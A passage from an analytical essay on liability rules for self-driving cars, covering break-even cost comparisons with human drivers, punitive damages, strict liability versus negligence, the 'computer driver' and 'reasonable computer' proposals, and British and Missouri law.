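| Both pay 40% (matching) | $400,000 | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| People pay 40%, the machine pays in full | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Both pay in full | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

Replacing the drivers prevents $800,000 of losses, but the firm gains an advantage of that size over human drivers only if both are charged in full. Matching gives it an advantage of $320,000, and charging only the machine in full gives it $200,000. Abbott is therefore right that a one-sided rule weakens the case for switching, although in this example liability for the machine is still half that for human drivers.

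Matching also weakens the firm's reason to prevent the two injuries that remain. Suppose an extra sensor would cost $60,000 over this mileage and prevent one of them. A firm that pays in full would avoid paying $100,000 by fitting the sensor, but a firm that pays 40% would avoid only $40,000, so it would do better to leave it off.

Full liability for a machine can cost as much as people pay now, or more. Suppose people cause losses of *L* and pay a share *s* of them, while the machine causes losses of *rL*. People then pay *sL* and full liability for the machine costs *rL*, which is less only when *r* is smaller than *s*. In the example, *r* is 20% and *s* is 40%, so full liability costs less than people pay now.

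The next table shows whether this holds at other values. People again cause losses of $1 million, and the last three columns show how much more or less the machine pays than people do.

| Machine's losses, as a share of people's | Machine pays in full | If people pay 15% | If people pay 40% | If people pay 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $50,000 less | $300,000 less | $600,000 less |
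| 20% | $200,000 | $50,000 more | $200,000 less | $500,000 less |
| 40% | $400,000 | $250,000 more | Equal | $300,000 less |
| 60% | $600,000 | $450,000 more | $200,000 more | $100,000 less |
| 90% | $900,000 | $750,000 more | $500,000 more | $200,000 more |

The argument for leniency is strongest when the machine is safer than people but not by enough to pass the break-even point. Suppose human drivers cause $1 million of harm and pay for 40% of it. A machine that causes 60% as much harm would prevent $400,000 of losses, but a manufacturer that paid for all the harm it caused would pay $200,000 more than the drivers did. Some firms might then not offer the service. Leniency is much less necessary for a machine that causes a tenth of the harm.

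The real values of both numbers are uncertain. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that the share of economic losses paid by motor insurance ranges from 86% for minor injuries to 12% for deaths. (These averages include people with nobody to claim against, so drivers probably pay a larger share of the harm they cause to others.) A machine may therefore have to be much better than people at avoiding deaths before full liability for the deaths it causes costs less than people pay now.

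Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 18% of its human benchmark, which would pass easily if people pay 40%. But insurers' researchers found that Waymo had 65% as many police-reportable crashes as human drivers in San Francisco, which would fail.

Both figures include crashes in which somebody else hit a Waymo, so neither measures fault. If human drivers caused half of the crashes they are in and Waymo's cars caused a fifth of theirs, the 18% would fall to about 7%. It would rise if Waymo's cars caused a larger share of their crashes than people do. Crashes also differ in how much harm they do, so the test should compare the losses for which each side is responsible, but nobody seems to have published those.

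### Exceeding: what is different about a firm

A manufacturer can correct a mistake in every car it runs, but until then every car may repeat it. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the firm withdrew it.

One software error can injure many people. That is a good reason to check a firm's software more thoroughly than the state checks any individual driver, but a weaker reason to charge the firm more for each injury. A firm that pays for every injury already pays a thousand times as much for an error that injures a thousand people, so a surcharge would count the repetition twice.

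Trial lawyers, among others, point out that a firm can pay. This matters because, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, an injurer who has less money than the harm he causes can't pay the full amount, so the threat of having to pay deters him too little. That explains why drivers with small insurance policies pay too little, but it gives no reason to charge a rich firm more than the harm. Similarly, the economist Gary Becker (1974) argues in *Crime and Punishment* that fines meant to reduce the total loss from offences should depend on the harm and not directly on the offender's income. A firm's wealth is therefore a reason to make it pay for the full harm. The harm from a single error across a very large fleet might exceed even the firm's wealth, which is a reason to require insurance.

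Drivers also have reasons other than the law to be careful. A driver who runs a red light may die in a crash, or may kill someone and have to live with it. The managers who decide how cautiously a driverless car approaches a junction are not in the car. The driver would therefore have more to lose even if the firm had to pay the same damages, so equal damages would deter the firm less.

Firms face other dangers, though. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian, a far heavier consequence than most careless drivers suffer. But that crash became notorious, and a firm whose cars cause a few more minor injuries than they should may never attract such attention. Firms' lack of guilt and personal danger is therefore a stronger argument for making them pay reliably for small injuries than for increasing awards in famous cases.

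Holding only the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle liable could also make other drivers less careful. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* models drivers who take less care when they think the road has become safer. If manufacturers paid for every collision regardless of what the other driver did, those drivers would have even less reason to be careful. Comparative fault would limit this problem because a careless driver would still bear part of the loss.

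### Damages when some injurers escape

Economists have a more precise reason for charging an injurer more than the harm costs. Suppose a harm costs *H* and only a share *p* of such harms leads to payment. If damages equal *H*, the injurer's expected payment is only *p* × *H*. Damages of *H*/*p* make the expected payment equal the harm, since *p* × (*H*/*p*) = *H*.

In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) give the example of a $1,000 harm that the authorities detect a quarter of the time. The right fine is $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm. They trace the formula to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Becker made the same point in a footnote, where he called the chance of avoiding conviction the intellectual justification for punitive damages.

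For an injury that costs $100,000, the rule gives these awards:

| Share of such injuries that lead to payment | Damages for each injury paid for |
|---|---|
| 25% | $400,000 |
| 40% | $250,000 |
| 90% | $111,000 |
| 100% | $100,000 |

Under this rule, what an injurer owes depends on the share of its own injuries that it pays for. If a company's cars record every collision and it pays for 90% of the injuries it causes, it should pay about $111,000 for each $100,000 injury, however often human drivers escape liability. A company that hides crashes should pay much more. The rule therefore doesn't treat human drivers' underpayment as a reason to charge firms extra. It would justify larger awards against careless drivers, but many drivers can't pay even the ordinary ones.

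Polinsky and Shavell (1998), *Punitive Damages*, concludes that courts should ordinarily award extra damages for deterrence only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, with an exception for people who gain satisfaction from malicious acts. The Benavides jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $43 million for its share of the compensation. By the *H*/*p* rule, that total would be right if Tesla paid for about 18% of the harm for which it is responsible in such crashes. Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials, so the share may well be below 100%, but three verdicts are too few to calculate it. Courts also consider how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, which this calculation leaves out.

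The rule is less exact under negligence. Suppose a $700 precaution would have prevented the $1,000 harm, and the chance of detection is still a quarter. Any fine above $2,800 makes the precaution worthwhile, because the expected fine then exceeds $700. If courts never made mistakes, a fine far above $4,000 would also do no harm, since a careful firm would never pay it. But if courts sometimes find a careful firm at fault, very large awards can push it to overspend on precautions or leave the market. This is a realistic worry, given the judges who assigned more fault to a self-driving taxi than to a human driver.

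The chance of having to pay, *p*, can also fall as a firm becomes more careful, for example because juries find fault less often. Greater care then saves the firm money by reducing both the harm it causes and the chance that it has to pay for that harm, so multiplying damages by the full 1/*p* may give it too strong an incentive to take care.

### The amount of driving

Liability can affect how much people drive as well as how carefully. Shavell (1980) points out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, even though careful driving still injures some pedestrians. The driver therefore has no reason to count those injuries when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and so drives only when the trip is worth more than its expected harm.

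Shavell extends the argument to taxis. Suppose a careful robotaxi fleet gives ten million rides a year and still causes five injuries of $100,000 each that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under negligence the company owes nothing, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability it owes $500,000, which adds five cents to each fare. The difference may matter more for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, because an empty car can circle the block for an hour without wasting anyone's time.

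This is a good argument for strict liability, but pedestrians also affect how many accidents happen by deciding how much to walk. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whose activity is more important to reduce, and on a city street I expect that to be driving.

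The other limit of strict liability arises when it applies only to machines. If robotaxi passengers pay the extra five cents while human drivers pay nothing for the injuries that careful driving causes, some passengers will drive themselves. If they injure more people per mile than the robotaxi would have, strict liability has reduced the safer kind of driving. Applying it to human drivers as well would avoid this.

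The result also changes once nearly every car drives itself. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell models that future and finds that strict manufacturer liability would tend to leave accident risks about where they would be with no liability. He proposes a form of strict liability under which damages go to the state. Whether strict liability makes people drive the right amount therefore depends on who is travelling, who is injured and who receives the damages.

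### Ignoring: why copy a failure?

One argument for ignoring the human record is that nobody chose it as a standard. Drivers pay too little partly because they have no money and lawyers turn away small cases, and neither reason justifies letting a solvent company underpay. Some of the leniency is also mercy for reasons that apply only to people, such as the age and remorse that the judge cited when giving Mary Fong Lau probation.

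Habit may also partly explain why people treat deaths caused by computer drivers differently from those caused by human drivers. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes the case of Henry Bliss, who in 1899 became the first person killed by a car in the United States. Prosecutors charged the taxi driver with manslaughter, but he was acquitted. As cars killed more people, individual deaths stopped being news, and the public came to accept them in exchange for mobility. Schneier expects the difference in treatment to shrink as people gain experience of computer drivers. That could make judgements fairer, or it could lead the public to accept these deaths too, as it did with ordinary cars.

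American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). Familiar dangers such as driving are therefore treated more leniently. Shavell accepts the requirement that an activity be dangerous but rejects the requirement that it be uncommon. A dangerous activity doesn't become less dangerous when more people take it up, and the total harm usually grows. If he is right, the lenient treatment of driving is a poor model for anything else.

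A less convincing argument for ignoring the human record is the comparison with drug trials, whose sponsors can't excuse deaths by saying that patients would have died anyway. Trials do depend on a baseline, because, as a reader replied under Schneier's post, researchers judge them by whether more people die with the drug than without it. Schneier also quotes a neurosurgeon's point that doctors end trials early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The comparison does raise a separate problem of consent, since pedestrians, unlike trial patients, don't agree to take part.

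The best reply to this position is that the human record affects what happens even if it deserves no respect. A passenger chooses between a robotaxi and a car with a human driver, and the price of each reflects what its driver or owner has to pay for injuries. In the break-even test, the share of injury costs that human drivers pay determines whether full liability makes the safer machine cheaper or more expensive than the drivers it replaces. Someone who chooses liability rules purely for their effects therefore needs to know the record, even if she doesn't want to imitate it.

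### What a lower total can hide

The break-even test adds up losses, and Koopman and Widen object to judging a driverless car mainly by that total. They accept that driverless cars should do less harm overall than human drivers, but they don't think this is enough. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

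*Risk, Courts, and Agencies* similarly argues that the distribution of risk matters partly for reasons of justice. Pedestrians who never ride in a safer car gain little from it. Compensation may not protect them either because, as Koopman and Widen note, people injured in historically disadvantaged areas are likely to receive less money. A firm that pays only what victims usually recover would therefore find it cheaper to test immature cars there, and matching the human record would preserve that incentive.

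Koopman and Widen also object that a good overall record shouldn't excuse a single reckless act. Courts don't excuse a drunk driver for running a red light just because he had driven perfectly for 40 years, and somebody who saves 1,000 lives does not get a "coupon for one free homicide". They think a car that cuts deaths in half shouldn't get one either. They want computer drivers to meet the standards of negligence and recklessness that already apply to people, with the manufacturer responsible, so in this respect they favour matching the written standard.

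A total can mislead in less dramatic ways too:

- A fleet that brakes without warning might be in twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and never be legally at fault. Koopman and Widen would therefore compare both at-fault crashes and all crashes with a human baseline.
- A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average older car even if its self-driving software makes it *more* dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.
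- The death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road, so a fleet can look safe by staying on easy ones.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a journalist to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot would save about half a million lives a year if every car had it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology replies that nobody dismisses a plane crash because planes are safer than cars, and that investigators find out what went wrong and try to prevent it from happening again. The article adds that people worry too little about cars.

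Koopman and Widen also face a serious objection. If a government rejects the car in Goodall's example, 900 more people die, and they matter as much as the 100 pedestrians even though nobody can name them. Given those numbers, I would find it hard to justify a permanent ban. In practice, though, a firm can often correct the fault and keep most of the benefit. A car that rolls through stop signs needs new software regardless of how many lives it saves elsewhere. American regulators already work this way. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under car safety standards, safety often means the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that regulators usually apply that idea to particular features through recalls, without asking whether the whole car is safer than a human driver.

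The break-even test helps to predict whether liability will discourage a safer service, but it can't show that the remaining harm is acceptable.

### Compensation, deterrence and punishment

Becker observed that American criminal proceedings seek a mixture of deterrence, compensation and vengeance, and that these goals partly conflict. The *H*/*p* rule creates a conflict between deterrence and compensation. Suppose a firm injures ten people, each of whom loses $100,000, and only four receive anything. To deter the firm properly, a court should award each of the four $250,000. The firm then pays $1 million, which equals its victims' total losses, but four people receive $150,000 more than they lost and the other six receive nothing.

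The natural baseline for compensation is the injured person's loss. The amount human drivers usually pay is a poor guide to what she needs, and copying it would be worst for people with grave injuries, who recover the smallest share of their losses. Paying her in full doesn't require treating the firm as a wrongdoer, since an insurer or a fund could pay her while the firm paid separately for the harm.

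Setting awards that deter harm requires two facts. The firm's chance of escaping payment determines how large the awards should be, and the share that human drivers pay determines whether those awards push passengers towards more dangerous cars. If they do, giving the firm a discount would weaken its incentive to prevent injuries, whereas making drivers pay more would preserve it. Charging drivers more may be politically difficult, because they far outnumber robotaxi companies. In that case, a temporary discount could be defensible for a machine that is clearly safer than people but hasn't reached the break-even point.

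The argument for matching the human record is strongest for punishment. Prosecutors rarely bring serious charges against sober drivers who make an honest mistake, partly because such drivers had no guilty mind. An engineer who failed in good faith to foresee an unusual crash has a similar claim to leniency, but managers who learn of a dangerous fault and keep the cars running do not. Large punitive awards may not hurt these managers, however. Polinsky and Shavell argue that punishing a corporation often leaves the culpable employees no worse off, while its shareholders and customers pay.

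## Proposals that judge the machine by a human driver's standard

If a driverless car runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg in a crosswalk, she can easily show that a careful driver would have stopped. But to win a product liability case, she may have to show what was wrong with the software and how a better design would have worked. Under several proposals, courts would judge the car's driving as they would a person's, so showing that a careful driver would have stopped would be enough.

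### The computer driver

The most detailed proposal is *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman. It suggests that legislatures create a legal category called the *computer driver*. The category is a fiction, since software owns nothing and can't pay damages, but it would let an injured person bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer over the way the car drove.

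*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) turns this standard into a draft statute. A court or jury would find the computer driver negligent if the car drove with less care than is expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) stresses that the comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one, so a company can't defend a crash by showing that many people drive just as badly.

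In the Santa Monica crash, for example, a jury could consider whether the Waymo was going too fast before the child appeared, as well as how quickly it braked.

The test should also discourage the harsher treatment of machines that Rachlinski and Wistrich found among judges. In their study, glare hid the pedestrian from both the human-driven taxi and the self-driving one. If an attentive person couldn't have seen him, the self-driving taxi wasn't negligent either. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges given this instruction would follow it.

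Manufacturers would keep the defences that drivers have, including comparative fault. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turns across the path of a speeding car because it predicts that the car will turn off, then stops in the car's lane. Suppose a jury puts 60% of the fault on the speeding driver and 40% on the robotaxi. A passenger who lost $100,000 could collect at least $40,000 from the manufacturer. The speeding driver would recover nothing in states that bar claims by people who are mostly to blame.

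The fiction also helps settle which government is in charge. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles as equipment, while the states license drivers and set the rules of the road. When software drives, the driver is equipment, so control over driving could shift to the federal government. Calling the software a driver keeps liability with the states. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that states should also be able to license computer drivers, ticket them and revoke their licences for reckless driving.

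### The cost of proving a defect

Koopman would keep product liability as a last resort. Koopman and Widen argue that claims based on fault handle everyday crashes more cheaply. Under the rule of *negligence per se*, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is generally negligent automatically, so proof that the light was red may be enough. A design defect claim usually needs engineers who can examine the software.

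To use invented numbers, suppose those engineers cost $150,000 and the pedestrian's claim for a broken leg is worth $60,000. A lawyer who earns a third of the award would make $20,000, so no sensible lawyer would take the case. If video of the red light is enough, the same case might cost a few thousand dollars. Since lawyers often turn clients away because of cost, cheaper proof could greatly increase the number of claims.

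The saving would be smaller when the parties dispute how a careful driver would have behaved. Deciding whether anyone could have seen a cyclist at dusk may take experts too, and the company holds most of the video. Koopman also objects to terms that force claims into private arbitration, because they reduce what each injury costs the manufacturer and can keep safety problems from the public. Such terms would normally bind passengers who accepted them, but not a pedestrian who never agreed to them.

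### When a person shares the driving

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, worry that manufacturers will escape liability because interactions between people and machines are so complicated. They therefore propose four operating modes, with rules for when responsibility passes between the human driver and the machine.

| Mode | Who is driving | Who answers for careless driving |
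|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A person | That person |
| Autonomous | The computer, with nobody supervising | The manufacturer |
| Supervisory | The computer, with a person expected to watch or take over | The manufacturer or the person, depending on the moment |
| Testing | The computer, usually with an employee watching | Normally the company, as developer or employer |

Supervisory mode is the difficult case. AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* quotes Koopman's basic rule that the computer driver has the duty of care whenever it is steering. If the computer asks the person to take over, or if she ignores warnings to pay attention, she has ten seconds to regain control before the duty passes to her. Under the draft statute, a court could not find her negligent during the protected part of the handover. At 60 mph the car covers 880 feet in ten seconds, and the manufacturer would be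 responsible for how it drove over that distance.

Two further rules are meant to keep the person from becoming a moral crumple zone. The car must monitor its driver effectively, and the driver must intervene when she could reasonably be expected to know she should. Under the proposal, the victims' families in the Gardena case could have sued Tesla simply because Autopilot ran a red light. The driver would probably still have shared the fault, because anyone whose car speeds towards a red light should know to brake.

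The ten-second period matches a United Nations standard for automated lane-keeping that Europe uses, according to Widen and Koopman's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Jurist, 2023). Ten seconds may be too short. People can react to a simple hazard in a fraction of a second, but *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that a complex situation can take them tens of seconds. A car might also hand over control when it is already in a situation nobody could recover from. A fixed period makes the law more predictable, but in such a case a court should still ask who created the danger.

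The civil rules would not protect the driver from prosecution. Some new cars let their drivers read or watch a video until the car prompts them to take over. Jurist points out that an owner's manual doesn't bind a criminal court, which could still hold the driver responsible for what the car did in the meantime. Koopman told Congress that one company planned to let customers play video games while its car drove, but would not commit to taking responsibility for a crash.

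### The reasonable computer

Abbott would keep strict liability until a manufacturer proved that its system was probably safer, on average, than a person. Courts would then apply negligence, judging what the machine did by a human standard rather than examining how engineers had designed it. The manufacturer would still pay for negligent driving. Strict liability would return if, for example, a manufacturer had predicted one death per 200 million miles and the actual rate was one per 50 million.

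The rule covers only tasks that a person could have done. If a crane's software drops a steel frame in the wrong place, the software has replaced an operator, so negligence could apply. If the crane tips over, the machine itself has failed, so strict liability still applies.

Abbott supports the more lenient rule with a calculation. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a machine causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the machine ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, but replacing the human driver with a second copy of the original machine would reduce it to 20. Abbott concludes that, at some point, it is worth weakening the incentive to improve machines to get more of them into use.

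The calculation shows how much adoption matters, but not that adoption requires a negligence rule. This machine causes a tenth as much harm as the human driver. By the break-even test, strict liability would make the machine more expensive than human drivers only if those drivers paid for less than a tenth of the harm they cause.

Abbott would still apply negligence to a system that is safer than people overall but worse at one part of the task, and thinks the manufacturer would probably be liable for that weakness. For example, if diagnostic software generally outperforms doctors but misses a lung cancer that a doctor should have found, the patient would probably win.

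In a second stage, once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a machine would have done. A driver's best efforts might then not be enough. Exceptions would apply if no machine was available, if one was prohibitively expensive, or if there was another overriding reason to have a human driver. Eventually, courts would compare machines with other machines.

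### Crashes that only one kind of driver could avoid

Abbott imagines a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car doing 40 mph. At that speed the car covers 59 feet a second and needs about 76 feet to stop under hard braking on a dry road. An attentive person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 164 feet to stop and would hit the child, while Abbott's self-driving car stops in about 100 feet.

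Now suppose that a software fault delays the self-driving car's brakes by one second, so it needs 159 feet to stop and hits the child. Under the computer driver test, the manufacturer was not negligent, because an attentive person would have hit the child too. The family would have to prove a defect instead. In Abbott's first stage, they would also lose the negligence claim, and they could not claim strict liability for the driving software. In his second stage, they would win, because other self-driving cars would have stopped.

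The reverse case is a hazard that human drivers can recognize but software can't. Suppose a police officer signals by hand for traffic to wait, no existing software can reliably read the signal, and a robotaxi drives on and hits someone. The manufacturer is liable under the computer driver test and in Abbott's first stage. The outcome in the second stage is less clear, because Abbott would let courts base the standard on the customary, average or safest technology in the industry. If all of that technology would have failed too, the manufacturer might avoid liability.

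| What happened | Computer driver | Abbott, first stage | Abbott, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine hits a child whom only a good machine could have avoided | Not negligent, but a defect claim is possible | Not liable | Liable |
| A machine ignores a signal that any attentive person would have understood | Liable | Liable | Possibly not liable |
| A careful person hits a child whom a machine would have avoided | Not liable | Not liable | Liable, if she could practicably have used a machine |
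| A careless person ignores a signal that machines can't read | Liable | Liable | Possibly not liable |

The last row follows from Abbott's treatment of black ice. He would excuse a driver who skids if a computer could not have avoided the crash either. The driver in his example met human standards, but the same reasoning would also excuse a driver who fell short of them. A court could avoid this result by holding every driver to the standard of a careful person or a good machine, whichever is safer.

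The first row describes a serious weakness of any purely human standard, because as machines improve, the standard would be further below what they can do. Widen and Koopman leave that problem to product liability, with its costs.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the 2024 Act, Britain judges a car against the standard of a careful and competent human driver before it reaches the road. In the Department for Transport's study of public perceptions, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues recommend that the government set detailed outcome measures for different kinds of deployment. Without them, neither manufacturers nor critics can easily show whether a car meets the standard.

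Compensation comes under a different law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which doesn't require the injured person to prove that anyone drove carelessly. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay, even if the injured person was in the driving seat. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. A victim who was partly at fault receives less. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was caused entirely by that person's carelessness in letting it drive itself. A policy can also exclude or limit cover for a policyholder who tampers with the software or knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update.

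If a self-driving car causes a cyclist £200,000 of losses, the car's insurer pays the cyclist the full sum. To recover that money, the insurer must then show that the manufacturer was negligent or sold a defective car. If it can't, it bears the cost and will probably pass it on through premiums. The Act doesn't make a software defect easier to prove, but it moves that task from the cyclist to an insurer that can afford engineers and may see the same fault in many crashes.

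For authorised cars, the 2024 Act also solves the criminal problem that Widen and Koopman identified, by giving the person in the driving seat immunity. BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* (2022) warned that companies might avoid responsibility by selling systems that fall just short of the definition of self-driving. This is still possible under the Act, because a driver-assistance car needs no authorisation as a self-driving car and its driver gets no immunity.

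Britain has yet to test most of this. The insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to cars the government recognises as self-driving. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. It was still consulting on the safety principles in 2026. On that timetable, no court will have applied the immunity by late 2026.

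### The Missouri bills

No American legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. Missouri had considered something similar that spring. A House committee amended House Bills 2069 and 2208 to assign liability for automated vehicles for product defects and for negligent operation, and the bills had reached a Senate committee by early April. They apparently had not become law when Greenberg Traurig wrote. Missouri does not carry bills over from one year's session to the next, so unless they passed in the session's last days, supporters would have to reintroduce them.

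Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, told the Senate committee in *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the change was premature. It argued that courts can adapt ordinary liability law to automated driving, that nobody has shown the existing rules to be inadequate, and that legislators could fill any gaps once lawsuits revealed them. It added that dozens of states have authorised such vehicles without special liability rules, and that new rules could create uncertainty and slow deployment. Casey also thinks that courts can manage without an overhaul.

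Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, a podcast episode, describes an early case that supports this view. A motorcyclist sued General Motors for negligent driving after a Cruise car changed lanes and hit him, and the company accepted that its car owed other road users a duty of care. The case settled, so it set no precedent, but it shows that a plaintiff can bring such a claim without a new statute.

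However, waiting for lawsuits to reveal the gaps works badly if the main gap is that people with small claims can't afford to sue. Courts would have no record of those claims, and confidential settlements reveal little more. Koopman also told Congress that some state laws already deflect responsibility from manufacturers. For instance, where a law names the automated system as the driver, an injured person may reasonably wonder whom to sue. Missouri's bills would have removed some of that doubt, and naming a defendant seems unlikely to make the law less certain.

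### Do these rules exceed the human record?

All of these proposals start from the written standard for human drivers, which assumes a sober and attentive driver. None is designed to match how often people answer for the harm they cause. Under these proposals, a manufacturer or insurer pays, and victims can find that company and it can usually afford the bill. Real drivers may flee, and many American drivers have too little insurance or none.

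The computer driver rule would therefore compensate victims more fully than they have been compensated in the United States, even though it applies the same negligence test to people and machines. The difference would be largest for severe injuries, where the limit on a driver's insurance policy matters most. It would grow if recordings from the car made carelessness easier to prove, though a company that fights every claim could offset some of that.

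In Britain, the 2018 Act goes further than the rules for human drivers mainly because the victim of a self-driving car doesn't have to prove carelessness. Ability to pay is much less of a problem there, because drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people and an industry-funded body compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.

Of these proposals, only Abbott's second stage would also increase human drivers' liability. That could narrow the gap between how the law treats people and machines without reducing manufacturers' liability, but only if drivers had enough insurance to pay.

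The proposals could lead to even less punishment than human drivers face, which is already light. Sober drivers who kill someone sometimes receive a fine or probation, or lose their licence. The computer driver and the reasonable computer are rules about damages, so neither would punish a manager who kept a dangerous fleet on the road. Koopman's licensing proposal would, however, let a state stop the fleet.

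A negligence test can make manufacturers pay for a larger share of the harm than human drivers do without discouraging safer cars, because it doesn't charge the manufacturer for every injury. Suppose again that human drivers cause $1 million of harm and pay for 40% of it, while a machine doing the same driving causes $600,000. If the manufacturer had to pay for all of that harm, it would pay $200,000 more than the drivers do. If a careful driver would have avoided 60% of the machine's harm, the computer driver rule would charge the manufacturer $360,000, which is $40,000 less than the drivers pay. The people who were hurt would bear the remaining $240,000, unless they could prove a defect or had insurance of their own.

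## Proposals that set a separate standard for manufacturers

A self-driving car can drive as well as a careful person and still be a defective product. In a product liability case, the court considers what the manufacturer could have built, so the manufacturer may owe damages for a crash that no human driver would have avoided. Some reformers think this standard is too lenient and would make manufacturers pay for nearly every injury involving their cars, while others think it is too strict and would excuse manufacturers once their cars are safe enough overall.

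### Finding a defect in driving software

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it is less safe than a reasonable consumer would expect. Under the *risk-utility test*, which most states use in some form, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented or reduced the injury.

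A driverless car that runs a red light clearly fails the consumer-expectation test, because passengers expect it to stop. But few people have any expectation about how software should tell a white lorry from a bright sky. Marchant and Bazzi note that courts have found this test especially unsuitable for complex technology that ordinary consumers don't understand.

They expect manufacturers to lose most cases in which the driverless car broke a traffic law. Cars that work properly don't usually run red lights, so a court may infer a defect from the violation itself. A very unusual cause would be a weak defence. In their example, a car mistakes a green balloon for a green light, and they think a jury would still make the manufacturer pay because it knew its software might behave dangerously in situations nobody had anticipated. If courts agree to infer defects from violations, simple cases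 will be cheaper to prove than Widen and Koopman fear. But the manufacturer can still insist that the injured person identify the specific fault, and a lawyer who prepares for that argument has to hire engineers.

Proof is harder when somebody else started the crash, because the injured person then has to show that the car should have avoided another person's mistake. Suppose the lawyer advances $150,000 for experts on a claim worth $300,000, in return for a third of the award. If the suit succeeds, the lawyer earns $100,000 and gets the experts' fees back out of the award. If it fails, the lawyer loses the $150,000. The lawyer therefore needs a better than 60% chance of winning to expect a profit. Suits against manufacturers have been rare. Since 2000, according to figures that Marchant and Bazzi cite, between 5,000 and 12,000 negligence claims over car crashes have ended each year, compared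 with fewer than 200 product liability cases against vehicle manufacturers. Most of that difference arises because drivers cause most crashes, but the cost of proof probably contributes.

Hindsight favors the injured person at trial. Suppose a manufacturer could make its software quicker to brake for anything that might be a pedestrian. Over 100 million miles, the change would prevent $500,000 of injuries to pedestrians, but the extra sudden stops would cause $700,000 of injuries in rear-end collisions. The manufacturer would be right to reject the change. But the jury sees one injured pedestrian, and her expert can testify that a few lines of code would have saved her. The manufacturer can explain the trade-off under the risk-utility test, but jurors may not be persuaded.

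General Motors argued that its pickup trucks with side-mounted fuel tanks were safer overall than rival models, whose tanks were more exposed to collisions from behind. Juries considered only side impacts, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages, though an appeals court overturned that verdict. Courts have also refused to let Honda defend its all-terrain vehicles by comparing them with snowmobiles and motorcycles. Marchant and Bazzi conclude from such cases that courts will mainly compare a driverless car with other driverless cars. If they are right, the human baseline matters little in existing product liability law, and a manufacturer gains little by showing that a person would have crashed too.

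### How juries may treat manufacturers

Marchant and Bazzi predict that jurors will be harsh on driverless-car companies. People tend to dread unfamiliar technologies, and juries have punished companies for weighing safety against cost, hiding problems and overstating how safe their products were. Jurors are also hard on companies whose safety products injure someone. This puts driverless-car companies in an awkward position, since they have to advertise their cars' safety to win customers.

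One of their examples is the motorcyclist who sued General Motors over a collision with a Cruise car. The police report put the fault entirely on him, but the company still settled, and his lawyer said the client was satisfied with the outcome. They doubt that any lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the car.

Most of Marchant and Bazzi's evidence for their forecast about juries comes from other products, such as weedkiller and ordinary cars. The Benavides verdict, which included $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, fits the forecast well. But Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials, and the car in Benavides had driver assistance rather than full self-driving. Marchant and Bazzi also accept that jurors may be more forgiving if they believe self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, or if the manufacturer has followed a recognised safety standard.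 They cite an estimate that liability could make up 5% to 34% of the annual cost of owning a self-driving car, but it excludes punitive damages and rests on admittedly rough guesses. Given these limits, the forecast is more a reason to watch early trials than to change the law now.

### Excusing cars that pass a test

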